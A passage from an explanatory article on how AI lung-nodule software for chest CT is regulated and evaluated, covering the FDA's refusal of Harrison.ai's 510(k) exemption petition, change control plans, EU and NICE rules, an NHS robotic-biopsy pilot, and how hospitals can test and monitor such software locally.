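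The FDA cleared both products for nodules found by chance, but not for nodules found by screening. RevealAI-Lung was trained on NLST screening scans, and 95% of Optellum's training nodules came from screening, but clearance also depends on which patients a company tested its product on. A screening scan found the 62-year-old woman's 9 mm nodule, so of these three products, only eyonis would be within its approved use.

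Neither score is a percentage risk of cancer. Optellum displays its 1-to-10 score beside a chart of how common cancer is at each score in a population where 30% of nodules are malignant. Suppose the chart shows 50% for a certain score. In a clinic where only 5% of nodules are malignant, and where cancers and benign nodules otherwise look the same, the odds would be

1 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 0.12

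which is a risk of about 11%. A doctor who took the chart at face value could send far too many people for biopsy.

### Should one clearance be enough?

On 22 October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies with one 510(k) clearance for detection or diagnosis software sell further products of those types without a new 510(k). For triage software, a company would need an earlier triage clearance. In return, the company would have to monitor each product after sale, train users and provide more information about the product (*Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*). The special controls would still apply, but the FDA would no longer check the evidence before the product went on sale.

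Median plans to develop products for cancers of the liver, pancreas, colon and prostate. Under the petition's proposal, it might have been able to use eyonis as its qualifying clearance and sell them without another 510(k), subject to the FDA's general limits on exemptions. The petition did not cover the category that includes Fujifilm's lung CT detector, but an earlier proposal did. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, US health officials proposed lifting 510(k) review for lung CT detection software and many other products. The Biden administration dropped the plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

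Harrison.ai argued that the current process keeps useful software from patients. Its article *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and an estimate that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. The company is particularly concerned about software that looks for more than 100 findings at once, which it says doctors outside the US already use. If every added finding needs its own expensive reader study, a company may remove findings from the US version, and patients would lose any benefit from them.

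Delay does harm if the software works, but these figures do not show that regulation is the main obstacle to its use. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Hospitals may also be slow to use AI because it costs too much, fits poorly with their computer systems, or seems of doubtful value. A shortage of radiologists is a reason to want software that saves time, but the Seoul trial found no time saved.

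The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the petition, arguing that success with one product is poor evidence about the next (RSNA, 2026). A company whose software can read mammograms has not shown that it can find lung nodules, which appear in different images and different patients. RSNA also warned that AI can miss a nodule without alerting anyone, and that the systems for catching such failures after sale are underdeveloped.

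Members of the American College of Radiology (2026) had similar concerns, but the College did not reject the idea outright. It asked for tighter conditions if the FDA agreed. For example, it said that clearance for software that reads chest X-rays should not exempt software that reads three-dimensional chest CT scans. It also wanted companies to take part in an independent national registry that compares results between hospitals. Its members feared that the work of checking products would fall on hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. A large academic centre might manage this work, but many small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

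The College also warned that products without a 510(k) would have no 510(k) summary, which is currently the main public source on how cleared software performs. Without a summary for eyonis, a hospital could have read the company's figures of 93.3% and 92.4% but would have had no official figures to compare them with.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, after 161 days. If it had not answered within 180 days, the petition would legally have counted as granted.

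One of the FDA's tests for an exemption is whether users can readily detect a harmful change in the device before it causes harm. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists could do this by looking at the images. Carey reports that the FDA disagreed because a patient's true diagnosis often isn't known until after the software has contributed to a mistake. The FDA gave the example of a mammogram, where a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether a warning is right.

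The same applies to lung CT. Suppose an update makes the software score the 62-year-old woman's cancerous nodule as low risk. Her radiologist can check that the software has marked a real nodule and measured it correctly. But the radiologist can't tell from the nodule's appearance whether it is cancer, and so can't tell that the score is wrong. The radiologist might find out three months later if the nodule has grown, or might never connect the later diagnosis with the software.

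The petition's supporters could reply that the same is true of software with a 510(k), since premarket review doesn't help a radiologist spot an error in one patient either. But it can show, before anyone relies on a product, that the product makes too many errors on hundreds of patients with known outcomes. That earlier test matters more if users can't spot the errors one at a time.

The FDA also said that detection and diagnosis software need different tests, so experience with one does not qualify a company for the other. It objected that manufacturers would decide whether their own monitoring plans were good enough. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency doubted how much monitoring after sale could achieve. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency believed it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

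For one type of detection or diagnosis software, every product the FDA cleared over several years had first been put on hold, at least partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance. The FDA took this as evidence that a past clearance does not guarantee sound testing, while Harrison.ai argued that the FDA's demands are unreasonable because even experienced companies fail to meet them at first.

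Both could be partly right, because the statistic doesn't separate holds that uncovered a dangerous weakness from those that concerned a minor flaw in the study. But it supports the FDA on the narrower question in the petition, since experience alone is a poor reason to stop checking if experienced companies regularly submit evidence that needs correcting.

Harrison.ai has since argued for replacing reader studies with cheaper tests of the software alone. The American College of Radiology was open to this when the users are fully qualified to read the images themselves. Zhu's trial and Google's Japanese study are reasons for caution, because in both, the software's own accuracy poorly predicted how well radiologists performed with it.

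### Change control plans

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a company describes how it wants to update a product, how it will test each update, and what result it must reach. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The company can then release updates that follow the plan without filing a new 510(k) for each one.

For example, a company might plan to retrain its nodule software every year on scans from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to keep at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on a locked set of test scans, and to be no less accurate than before for any important group of patients. The company could then release a version with 87% sensitivity and 82% specificity if it also met the patient-group requirement, but not one with 76% specificity. Extending the software to detect liver tumours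 would be outside the plan and need a new submission.

Such a plan would address some of the dataset shift that occurs as scanners and patients change. But repeated attempts on the same test scans could inflate the scores, as with LUNA16, so a good plan would limit the number of attempts or add new scans.

Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said it does not solve the main problem. This seems right, because change control plans make it easier to improve a product the FDA has already cleared, whereas the petition was mostly about selling new ones. RSNA wants the plans to be compulsory, with a way for both radiologists and companies to report problems to the FDA. It also points out that banning all changes can be unsafe, because unchanged software may become less accurate as the conditions around it change.

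### European rules

In the European Union, a company needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation to sell its software. Software that informs a diagnosis is generally at least class IIa, and class IIb if a wrong result could cause serious harm or lead to surgery. For both classes, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, called a notified body, checks the company's evidence and quality system. The company must also keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale.

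The regulation has applied since May 2021, but some older products can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions. Those rules let manufacturers certify some software themselves. A hospital therefore can't tell from a CE mark alone how closely anyone outside the company has examined a product, and should ask which rules the product falls under.

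The EU's AI Act classes AI products as high-risk if they need a notified body's approval under the device rules, and it adds further duties for them. Manufacturers will have to document their training and test data, keep automatic records of how the software runs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the software, and watch for problems. These duties do not yet apply to lung CT software. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028.

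Most of these duties concern how a company builds and monitors its product. They could make it easier to find out why software failed in a particular group of patients. Neither law requires a randomised trial showing that patients live longer.

### NICE's answer for the NHS

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) faced the second decision, whether the health service should use products that companies may already sell. Its 2023 guidance gives different answers for different patients:

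| Reason for the chest CT | NICE's position on detection software |
|---|---|
| Symptoms that suggest lung cancer | Research only |
| A reason unrelated to lung cancer | Research only |
| Targeted lung cancer screening | Centres may use it if they collect more evidence |

The restriction to research covers 11 products, including ones from Siemens Healthineers, Coreline Soft and Aidence. Although the software may be used in screening, NICE found too little evidence in its *Recommendations* to choose between products, so this permission is not an endorsement of any of them.

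The Warwick review, which supplied most of the evidence, found no relevant published studies for 5 of the 13 products that NICE considered, and only one study of accuracy in people with symptoms. Results from screening might not apply to people with symptoms, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*, because they more often have other lung diseases, which can produce spots that software mistakes for nodules. Their scans may use a full radiation dose and contrast dye, and the person reading them may not specialise in chest CT.

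False alarms also matter more for patients scanned outside screening. In Geppert's economic model, using the software made these patients' health slightly worse overall because the anxiety of extra follow-up outweighed the benefit of finding more cancers. NICE considered this possible but uncertain. The model assumed that 94.9% of people with symptoms had nodules, which the committee's clinical experts thought was too high.

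The model's favourable result for screening was based on a price of £2 a scan and changed little when the price was varied from £1.50 to £6. That result would not hold in the US, where Median expects Medicare to pay hospitals $601 to $700 each time they use eyonis. The two products do different jobs, but software would have to achieve far more to be worth hundreds of dollars a scan.

NICE's guidance predates the Seoul trial, which provides some of the evidence NICE asked for. NICE wanted to know how software affects doctors' decisions and reading times in practice, because all nine studies of reading time had found a saving but took place at least partly under laboratory-like conditions. In Seoul, radiologists recommended follow-up scans about twice as often with Coreline Soft's software as without it, and saved no time. The trial's participants were having health checks, so the result doesn't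 settle what would happen in NHS screening, but it strengthens the case for collecting the evidence NICE asked for.

### An NHS pilot with robotic biopsy

In a pilot announced in January 2026, the NHS is also using Optellum's software to estimate cancer risk and pick out high-risk nodules at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. Doctors then sample the nodules by robotic bronchoscopy, using a robot to guide a thin tube through the airways. Fierce Biotech's *Optellum tapped by NHS for AI-powered lung cancer diagnostic initiative*, which draws on a company press release, reports that the robot can reach nodules as small as 6 mm. The pilot should later expand to two other London trusts, King's College Hospital and Lewisham and Greenwich.

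Piloting a risk score together with a change to the biopsy makes sense, because a score is more useful if doctors can act on it. In LungIMPACT, faster X-ray reports barely shortened the wait for a diagnosis because the waits for scans and biopsies stayed the same. Changing the biopsy as well could avoid that problem.

The software's contribution will be harder to work out. If patients get a diagnosis two weeks sooner, the reason could be the score, the robot or the extra staff. Easier biopsies might also lead doctors to sample nodules they would otherwise have watched. The hospitals could separate these effects by offering a robotic biopsy to everyone who needs one and showing doctors the score for only half the patients, chosen at random. They would then have to count biopsies of benign nodules as well as cancers found.

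### What a hospital can check for itself

Many radiology practices find that AI does not perform as expected on their own patients, according to RSNA. A hospital can reduce this risk by testing a product on its own stored scans before buying it. The test should use consecutive patients where possible, include the scanners and slice thicknesses the hospital uses, and allow enough follow-up for cancers to appear. The hospital should choose the threshold before it looks at the results.

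Such a test is much better at measuring false alarms than missed cancers. Suppose that a clinic scans 3,000 people a year and 30 of them have cancer. If the software has the accuracy in the FDA's eyonis summary, the 95% margin of error after a year would be

specificity: 1.96 × √(0.8025 × 0.1975 ÷ 2,970) = 1.4 percentage points

sensitivity: 1.96 × √(0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 30) = 13 percentage points

The clinic would know its false alarm rate quite precisely, but could not tell whether the software catches 85% of cancers or 75%.

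The next step is silent running, in which the software processes new scans but radiologists don't see its output. This can reveal technical faults, such as scans that never reach the software, without affecting anyone's care. It can also test a company's claims quickly. If 1% of people have cancer, the eyonis figures in the FDA summary imply that the software will flag about 20% of scans, while those in the company's announcement imply 8.5%. This clinic does 250 scans a month, so the software would flag about 51 by the first set of figures and 21 by the second. If both sets use the same threshold, a month would usually be enough to show which is closer to the clinic's actual rate.

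During silent running, the software may flag a cancer that the radiologist has missed. The hospital should have someone review strong disagreements promptly, because leaving them unread for months could harm patients. It should also review a random sample of scans on which the software and the radiologist agreed. Otherwise it would overlook cancers that both had missed, a likely problem in the 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN comparison.

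Once radiologists start using the software, the hospital has to watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change in performance. Tracking the share of scans that the software flags is an easy way to get an early warning. If it normally flags 20% of 250 scans a month, chance alone would rarely push that above 28%. If the share reaches 35% one month, the hospital should check whether it has a new scanner, different patients or an updated version of the software. A hospital that keeps a fixed set of local scans can compare the old and new versions directly, which is one reason RSNA wants companies to keep earlier versions available.

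Software can keep flagging scans at the same rate while missing more cancers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, a clinic would need about 250 cancers from before the drop and 250 from after it. A clinic with 30 cancers a year would need more than eight years for each period, but a hundred such clinics sharing their results would collect 250 cases in about a month. This is a strong reason to join a shared registry such as Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology already runs. A registry still depends on hospitals following patients long enough to learn who had cancer.

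Monitoring the software also cannot show whether it is improving care, because that requires a comparison. NICE suggests auditing results before and after a centre adopts the software, or running a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns centres to use the software or go without it. The trial would provide more convincing evidence. A health service that plans to introduce the software gradually could randomise the order in which its hospitals receive it, then compare those using it with those still waiting.
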